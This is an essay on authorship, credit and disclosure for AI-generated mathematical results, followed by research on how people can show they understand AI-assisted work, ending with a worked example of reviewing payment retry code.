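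Lazić, of Saarland University, compares this to a professor who gives a problem to a doctoral student. The student solves it after months of work. The professor thanks the student, makes cosmetic changes and publishes the solution as sole author, with a note that it is "student generated, professor verified." Most academics would consider this misconduct, even though the professor disclosed everything.

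The obvious reply is that the professor has harmed a student, who needs the credit to build a career, while a model has no career. Lazić anticipates this and finds it ironic, because he thinks the same people speak of "conversations with AI" and discuss whether AI is sentient. His answer works only against people who believe that models have interests. His objection is stronger if it is about harm to other mathematicians, who compete for jobs and grants partly on what they have proved and so lose out if someone gets credit for typing a request.

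Lazić doesn't estimate how many papers fit his description, and he wrote in August, before the papers discussed above. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't fit it, because they understood the algorithm and proved further results with it. Khanna, Putterman and Song are closer to the professor in his story, who also verifies and polishes, but their work on the presentation went well beyond cosmetic changes. If the student in the story had written something almost nobody could read, a professor who turned it into a clear paper would deserve some of the credit.

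### Should AI companies explain how they got a result?

So far, the duty to disclose has fallen on the person who used the model. In September 2026, Peter Woit, who writes a blog at Columbia University, argued in *A Modest Proposal* that the laboratory that built the model should share this duty. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Woit thought mathematicians should ask exactly how the company had produced the proof, as well as whether it was correct.

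He proposed borrowing a standard from experimental science, where researchers must describe the setup that produced their results. A company would explain which AI agents and training data it used, what prompts it gave the agents, and when. Other mathematicians could then adopt the methods. They could also judge a result differently depending on whether it came from a bare request to solve a problem or depended on human insight.

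The record could also help settle who was first. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had already worked on Navier–Stokes for a year with some help from AI agents. OpenAI, in an account quoted by Woit, says it began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumor that it later realized was related to Alpöge. Dated prompts and details of the training data would help outsiders judge whether the model had benefited from the earlier work.

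Several readers objected. One pointed out that anyone can check a formal proof, and that nobody requires human mathematicians to explain their inspiration. Woit answered that he mainly wanted to help mathematicians understand what the new tools can do and how to respond to them, rather than to have the result repeated. Another reader noted that outsiders couldn't repeat the work anyway without access to the model. A third doubted that mathematicians could make the companies comply.

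An employee who fears a penalty for disclosing AI help may understate a model's contribution, while a company that sells AI has an interest in overstating it. The Leiden working group warns that announcements can exaggerate the role of automated tools and undervalue earlier human work. One of Woit's readers suspected that OpenAI withholds prompts to avoid admitting human guidance. This was speculation, but publishing the prompts would show whether people guided the model.

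Commercial secrecy can also delay an explanation. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

Later that September, nine leading researchers made a stronger demand. Their Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of them about advising it. The group is independent, and its members are unpaid. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that others can't use. According to Woit, it also asks them to release details of how they obtain results.

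OpenAI disclosed some of this when it released its results in October. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about one group of results for every 11 problems, so readers can see that the model did not solve everything it tried. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes procedures for revising and citing the papers and promises to improve its citations and explanations in future releases.

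The Association for Human Mathematics complained that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request, and it called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power." More disclosure wouldn't answer this complaint, because the association objects to the company doing the work at all.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams report much of what Woit asked for, including the original task, the length of the session and the absence of human input. They don't give the prompts, the model's version or its training data. Because the session took place before Anthropic contacted them, they had to rely on the company's account of how its model found the algorithm. They can take full responsibility for the mathematics, but only Anthropic can answer for that account.

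### Three ways to sign the paper

People usually list themselves as authors and add a statement about the model. Readers then know whom to ask about a mistake, and the authors have a reason to check the work carefully. But a citation or a list of publications includes the names without the statement, so a hiring committee might see "Fischer, 2026" and assume that he had the idea. Fischer reduces this risk by putting the disclosure in his abstract, which more people will read than a note at the end.

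Another option is to publish without a human author, as already happens with results that companies release themselves. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) gives "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author of one preprint and "OpenAI" as the author of another. Neither entry credits a person with the model's idea, but "OpenAI" at least identifies a company that can correct the paper and answer complaints, which a model can't do. Readers can't tell from either name whether any person understands the proof.

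A paper could instead credit people as verifiers or expositors, for checking the result or explaining it. The spanning tree paper might then include the line "Main ideas by 6.2 Astra, verified and rewritten by Khanna, Putterman and Song." This kind of credit is more accurate than an ordinary list of authors, but it would be unfair to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who also proved results of their own. "Verifier" is also vague, since it could describe someone who ran Lean or someone who spent a month checking every line.

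The larger problem is that these titles may not help anyone's career. Bachman points out that mathematicians get grants, promotions and permanent jobs through credit for proving theorems. If explaining a model's proof brings much less credit, fewer people will do it, just when hundreds of new proofs need explaining. He therefore wants new forms of recognition for human contributions.

The right choice depends on what the person did. People who add substantial results are authors by ordinary standards, and a statement on the first page can credit the model with the rest. Someone who understands a model's proof and makes it readable is better called an expositor, but until journals recognize that role, they can reasonably be listed as an author with a clear statement of their role. Both kinds of contributor can have authorial warrant, even though the idea first came from the model. Someone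 who only typed the request and ran the proof through Lean should not claim authorship, but can be named as the contact.

### Why publishers don't accept models as authors

Publishers generally refuse to list a model as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, for example by declaring a conflict of interest or signing a copyright agreement. The Leiden working group takes the same position. This policy ensures that a person or an organization is responsible for every published paper.

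The rule that only people can be authors settles only who is responsible for the work. When the main idea came from a model, readers who are used to authors being the discoverers will credit the people who signed the paper. If one person typed the prompt and nobody else was involved, that person is the only possible author, however little they contributed.

The rule also doesn't ensure that anyone understands the proof. A person can accept responsibility for a theorem because Lean has confirmed it, and will probably never face consequences. For example, arXiv's ban for careless submissions would not apply to an author who submits a correct proof with genuine references but can't explain the proof.

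AGMAI describes a stricter norm, under which authors should understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If journals enforced this, people could no longer become authors just by prompting a model. But some correct and important theorems would have no eligible author, at least until someone had worked out why they are true. Levy warned that a strict rule would also leave work by large scientific collaborations without an eligible author.

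## How can someone show that they understand AI-assisted work?

People show that they understand a piece of work by using what they know about it, for example to answer an unexpected question or fix a mistake. A recipient can learn a lot from watching someone do this for a few minutes. But every such test takes time, favors some people over others and could be passed to some extent with a model's help.

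### What understanding lets a person do

Colleagues have to judge a person's understanding by what that person can do, because they can't observe it directly. The table lists six abilities, with examples from the supplier report.

| Ability | What the author could do |
|---|---|
| Explain the work in their own words | Tell the manager, without looking at the report, why a new supplier would save money |
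| Give reasons for its main choices | Say why the report compares costs over three years and not one |
| Predict the effect of a change | Say whether the recommendation would survive a doubling of shipping costs |
| Find a planted error | Notice that someone has put a monthly price in a column of yearly prices |
| Name its limits | Say that nobody has tested the new supplier's parts in cold weather |
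| Repair it | Correct the costs and the recommendation after a price rise |

A person may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an author could explain the savings fluently and still miss the monthly price. Understanding in this sense is close to what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant. The programmer Simon Willison applies a similar standard to code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that he doesn't call work vibe coding if the programmer has reviewed, tested and understood every line, even if a model wrote all of it.

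Length and polish don't demonstrate these abilities, because a model can produce forty fluent pages from a one-line request. A signed declaration shows only that someone was willing to sign it. The engineer in the NSPE case, for example, sealed plans after a cursory look.

### A trial with programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomized trial they ran for Anthropic with 52 programmers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One was a timer that kept printing while other parts of the program ran, and the other looked up records and handled missing ones.

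Half of the programmers had a chatbot that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain the library's main concepts. According to Anthropic, the participants knew that a quiz would follow, but also that they should work as fast as possible.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognize them. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. All of them completed the second program, whereas four of the 26 without AI did not.

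Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the chatbot.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
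| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The first three groups scored about as well as people without AI, or better. The two people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who had the chatbot write everything, except that they then asked why the code worked. But two people are very few, and nobody assigned participants to these groups, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz tested knowledge of the library, so it doesn't show how well people could have explained the programs they had just handed in.

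### Later experiments with people's own code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) have since tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to do two small programming tasks, one with a chatbot and one without. The participants didn't know that a test would follow. The researchers then planted four errors in each finished program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked its author to find them.

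People found 88.5% of the errors in programs they had written themselves, 80% in programs they had made with the chatbot, and 66.9% in a program they had never seen. Working with the chatbot therefore left them with some understanding, but less than they would have gained by writing the code. It also saved about ten minutes of programming per task, while the search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. For a program this small, using the chatbot is worthwhile unless a missed error would be expensive.

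The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* found a larger gap in memory. Students who used ChatGPT scored higher on a programming task than those who didn't (0.89 compared with 0.69), but right afterward only 14 of the 29 who had used it could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 22 of the 26 who hadn't. Forgetting a line is weak evidence that someone didn't understand it, but a person who never took in any of the code can hardly explain it.

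In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a game like tic-tac-toe on a web page. Some used a coding agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. The students with the agent built better games in less time but did much worse on twelve questions about their own code. They had more trouble recognizing parts of it and saying what those parts were for. The researchers found no clear gap on questions about how the page would behave if a snippet changed.

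Some smaller studies found no harm. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. In another, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people worked faster on an existing program with GitHub Copilot but understood the program no better than without Copilot. Experiments this small can easily miss a moderate difference. Qiao and colleagues also found that people who often checked the code as they went understood it better, which fits the results from Anthropic's trial.

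These experiments lasted an hour or two. The three whose models are known used much weaker models than people have now. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for its user to fix and learn from, but Oertel and colleagues suggest that its code may be closer to what a programmer expects and so easier to follow.

### Why people overrate their own understanding

Most people who send work they don't understand probably believe they understand it. *Irresponsible Counselors (2026)* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt sure they knew how things such as bicycles and zippers work. Their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. In a later experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people who read an explanation of an AI system's behavior felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting what it would do next.

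This illusion may help explain the placebo effect mentioned earlier, in which people overrate their own ability after getting help from AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve (2026)* points to models' fluent explanations as a cause, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)* cites research suggesting that people who rely on outside systems can mistake those systems' knowledge for their own.

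But people can sometimes tell when they understand their work less well. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent's users recognized that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. Oertel and colleagues asked 33 people to rate their understanding of both programs before searching for errors. Those who gave higher ratings found errors faster. Still, 18 of the 33 rated the two programs equally, although people did worse on average with the chatbot's program. A sender's confidence is therefore some evidence of understanding, but a better test is to close the file and explain the work aloud before sending it.

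### Five ways to show understanding

| Method | What it shows | Cost to both sides | How a model could supply the answer | Whom it disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Whether the sender can explain, justify and predict | Both give the same 10 or 15 minutes, and the recipient has to read the work first | Through a hidden chatbot or rehearsed answers | Nervous speakers and people using a second language |
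| A rationale the sender wrote | Why the sender made the main choices | Perhaps half an hour to write and a few minutes to read | It can write the whole rationale | Slow writers and people using a second language |
| A check anyone can repeat | That the result holds in the cases checked | The sender builds it, and the recipient runs it and judges what it covers | It can write the check along with the work | People without the necessary data, software or training |
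| A small change on request | Whether the sender can find the right place and repair it | Perhaps 20 minutes for the sender, and some thought for the recipient | It can make the change if nobody is watching | People who work slowly or badly under observation |
| Process evidence, such as drafts and logs | What the sender did, and in what order | Little to record automatically, but a lot to read | It can invent drafts and notes afterward | People who plan in their heads or have confidential notes |

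### Live questions and quizzes

Universities have tried live questioning on a large scale. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams on programming. The exams took about 180 staff hours in total, or nearly nine minutes each.

Sarne and colleagues tried a cheaper exam at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, in a course with 247 students who were free to use AI for their programs. Each student sat alone in a room with cameras and typed answers to three questions from a model. The model was given the student's program, generated questions about particular lines and made the next question harder after a good answer. Students had 16 minutes, and the model cost at most $1.37 per exam on average.

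On two of the three exercises, almost every student's program scored at least 90 out of 100 on automated tests, but scores for explaining those programs ranged from 15 to 100. On the other exercise, students who explained their code well had not, on the whole, written better code (a correlation of −0.07). Students who explained their code well did tend to have higher average university grades (a correlation of 0.42). These results suggest that the exam measured something the finished programs didn't show, though that may partly be a general talent for exams. The researchers haven't compared the model's scores with those of human examiners. Five students appealed against the oral exam, and staff upheld all five appeals at least in part.

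The exam didn't penalize AI use itself. One student's code showed strong signs of a model's style, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. Sarne and colleagues kept doubts about who wrote a program out of the grade and recorded them separately for staff to review.

A person can prepare for live questions by rehearsing with a model. That helps most when the questions are predictable, and someone who rehearses until they can handle unexpected ones has learned the material. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) has physics students defend AI-assisted programs after he removes the comments that explain what each part of the code does. Secretly using a chatbot during an assessment is a more serious problem than rehearsing with one. In an early pilot of Anthropic's trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without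 AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings, and some used it for the quiz.

Live questions can also make a capable person look ignorant. Sarne and colleagues had students type rather than speak so that they could revise an answer before sending it. Students could take the exam in Hebrew or English, and some had extra time. The model was instructed not to mark anyone down heavily for forgetting a variable's name, and to stop the exam if a student wrote that they were panicking. Even so, switching between the two languages garbled one answer. A reviewer at work can make similar allowances by asking questions in a chat window or letting a colleague use notes. These allowances also make it easier for the colleague to consult a model unnoticed, so they work best between people who have some reason to trust each other.

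Written quizzes take less of the recipient's time but are hard to design. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), researchers gave people two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions about a program. The questions covered its purpose, its structure, how to modify it and what it would do when it ran. The time limit kept people from waiting until the quiz to read the code, but such limits also penalize slow readers. Balepur and colleagues had a model write questions about each student's program. To check that nobody could guess the answers from the wording, they gave some of the questions to two people who had never seen the code. The two got 38% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

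### Rationales, checks, changes and records

A short written rationale is the easiest thing to ask for. It is most useful when it names an alternative the sender rejected and explains why, since the work itself often doesn't show this. But a model can also supply a plausible alternative, so the rationale is better as a starting point for questions than as a substitute for them. Some of the software projects described earlier ban AI-written explanations for this reason.

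A repeatable check is more useful to a recipient who mainly needs to know whether the work is right. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) want contributors to back up their changes with evidence that maintainers can reproduce, which moves some of the work back to the sender. They cite curl, a program for transferring data, which stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after the share of valid ones fell from over 15% to under 5%. A maintainer can reject a false report much faster if it has to include steps for triggering the flaw.

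Such evidence covers only the cases someone checked. Li and colleagues examined three quantum computing software packages and found that nearly 99% of the tests simulated machines with 20 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) or fewer. Exact simulation becomes impractical beyond a few tens of qubits, so code can pass every test and still be wrong at larger sizes. The sender may not know this, because people can run a check without understanding what it leaves out.

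Asking for a small change tests whether a person can use what they know. Balepur and colleagues gave their students 20 minutes to add a new way of winning to their game, color the symbols and add a reset button, all without the agent. Students who had built the game with the agent did slightly better, despite understanding their code less well, but they had started from better code. When the researchers accounted for that, these students did worse. A reviewer who asks for a change should therefore choose one that the existing code doesn't make easy, and ask why the change works.

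Records of how someone worked can answer an accusation that they did no work, but they are weaker evidence that the person understands the result. Oertel and colleagues reviewed recordings of everyone in their experiment and found that people checked the chatbot's programs in much the same ways as their own. For example, 25 people ran the test suite on their own program, and 27 ran it on the chatbot's. Yet people found fewer errors in the chatbot's code, and ten admitted that they had checked it only superficially. One had thought, "tests pass, zap, done." A log of these checks would have looked almost the same in both cases.

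More detailed records may reveal more about a person's understanding. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who approved the agent's edits file by file correctly answered 78% of questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically. However, only seven students approved edits file by file, and they already knew more about web programming than the others.

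### Five questions about a payment program

Suppose a programmer at an online shop submits this code, which a model wrote. The code tries to charge a customer again when the payment company doesn't reply.

```
key = saved_key(order)
for attempt in range(3):
    reply = charge(order, key)
    if reply != "none":
        return reply
    wait(2 ** attempt)
return "unknown"
```

The code makes up to three attempts. If it gets a reply, whether the bank accepted or declined the card, it stops. Otherwise it waits one second after the first attempt, two after the second and four after the third. The key identifies the payment. When the payment company receives a key it has seen before, it sends back the earlier result and doesn't charge the customer again.

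A reviewer could ask:

1. What prevents a double charge if the first reply is lost?
2. Why doesn't the code try again after the bank declines a card?
3. What would happen if the first line moved inside the loop and created a new key each time?
4. What should the customer see after three attempts with no reply?
5. The code sometimes waits for no reason. When, and how would you fix it?

Here are a weak and a strong answer to two of them:

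| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What prevents a double charge? | "It uses a key, which is the standard way to make retries safe." | "All three attempts send the same key, because we get it before the loop starts. If the first charge went through, the payment company recognizes the key and just repeats its answer. We save the key with the order, so this still works if our program restarts." |
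| What should the customer see? | "That the payment failed." | "That we're still checking. The charge may have gone through. If we say it failed, the customer may place a new order, which gets a new key, and pay twice. I haven't written the part that checks later, so we can't launch this yet." |

The weak answer about the key is true of most payment programs, so someone could give it without reading this one. It would earn at most three out of five points on Sarne and colleagues' exam, because it explains what the code does but not why that works here, and full marks require both. The weak answer about the customer is wrong, and acting on it could cause the double charge the key is meant to prevent. The strong answer also names a limit that the reviewer might not have known about.

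The other questions have short answers too. A bank that has just declined a card will probably decline it again a second later. If each attempt used a new key, the payment company would treat it as a separate payment and could charge the customer three times. A test that only imitates a first request that never arrives would not reveal this, because the customer still pays once. The test has to imitate a request that arrives and a reply that gets lost. The pointless wait is the four-second pause between the third attempt and giving up, which the programmer can fix by skipping it.

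A current model could probably answer all five questions if the reviewer sent them by email. In a conversation, the reviewer can follow up by asking where the program saves the key or what happens if two copies of the program handle the same order. A good answer doesn't have to be eloquent. "Same key every time, so they see one payment" shows more understanding than the weak answer in the table, and someone who doesn't speak the language well can still say it.

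### How much to ask

Questions are worth asking when, on average, they save more money than they cost in working time. Suppose that questioning a colleague costs the company $40 and reveals a serious mistake in 2% of cases. It then pays for itself if such a mistake would cost more than $2,000. A mistake in a script that renames someone's own photos will rarely cost that much, but one in code that charges thousands of customers easily could. Anyone can make a rough estimate like this for their own work.

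For a small task that is easy to undo, asking whether it worked may be enough. For a weekly sales report, a manager could ask about the main choice and the main limit. Payment code, safety calculations and legal advice justify questions about all six abilities, a change made while the reviewer watches, and a second reader who knows the subject.

Many developers already divide their work in a similar way. For *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues based guidelines on answers from 860 developers at Microsoft, then tested them with another 258 at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer. Developers described delegating work they could verify while keeping judgment and accountability for themselves.

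Tests can substitute for the sender's understanding when a correct result is easy to recognize and the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the work. Engelhardt's rule is that people can safely delegate a task if they can still validate the result. Someone can use code that renames photos without understanding it, because they can check the new names. But a physics simulation can produce a convincing graph that is wrong, so its user has to know which checks to ask for.

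Engelhardt also explains that people can trust a standard software library they have never read because millions of others have used it and would probably have noticed a serious fault. This reason doesn't apply to a program that a model has just written, because nobody else has used it.

If the sender can't judge part of the work, an expert can check that part instead. The programmer at the online shop might write, "I can't judge the retry code, but Priya from the payments team has read it and will maintain it." The recipient then knows whom to ask and who can repair the code. This doesn't work if Priya only glanced at the code, or if the manager asked for the programmer's own judgment.

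### Why unaided work deserves the same questions

People could hand in work they didn't understand long before language models, for example by copying code from a website or reusing an old spreadsheet. Sarne and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed automated tests struggled to explain them. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people missed more than a tenth of the errors planted in code they had written themselves less than about two hours earlier.

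Reviewers do better to ask everyone the same questions, according to what is at stake, because questioning only those who disclose AI help gives everyone a reason to stay silent. Questioning people whose work looks AI-generated will often single out those who have a formulaic style or write in a second language. Asking everyone also lets someone who used a model show that they understand the result, which may restore some of the trust they lost by disclosing it.

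People on average understand AI-assisted work less well, so a reviewer should expect more weak answers about it and keep asking after getting one. But a reviewer can infer little about a particular colleague from that average, so the use of a model alone isn't a good reason for more scrutiny. Someone who used a model and can explain why every attempt sends the same key is a safer author of payment code than someone who typed each line by hand and can't explain it.
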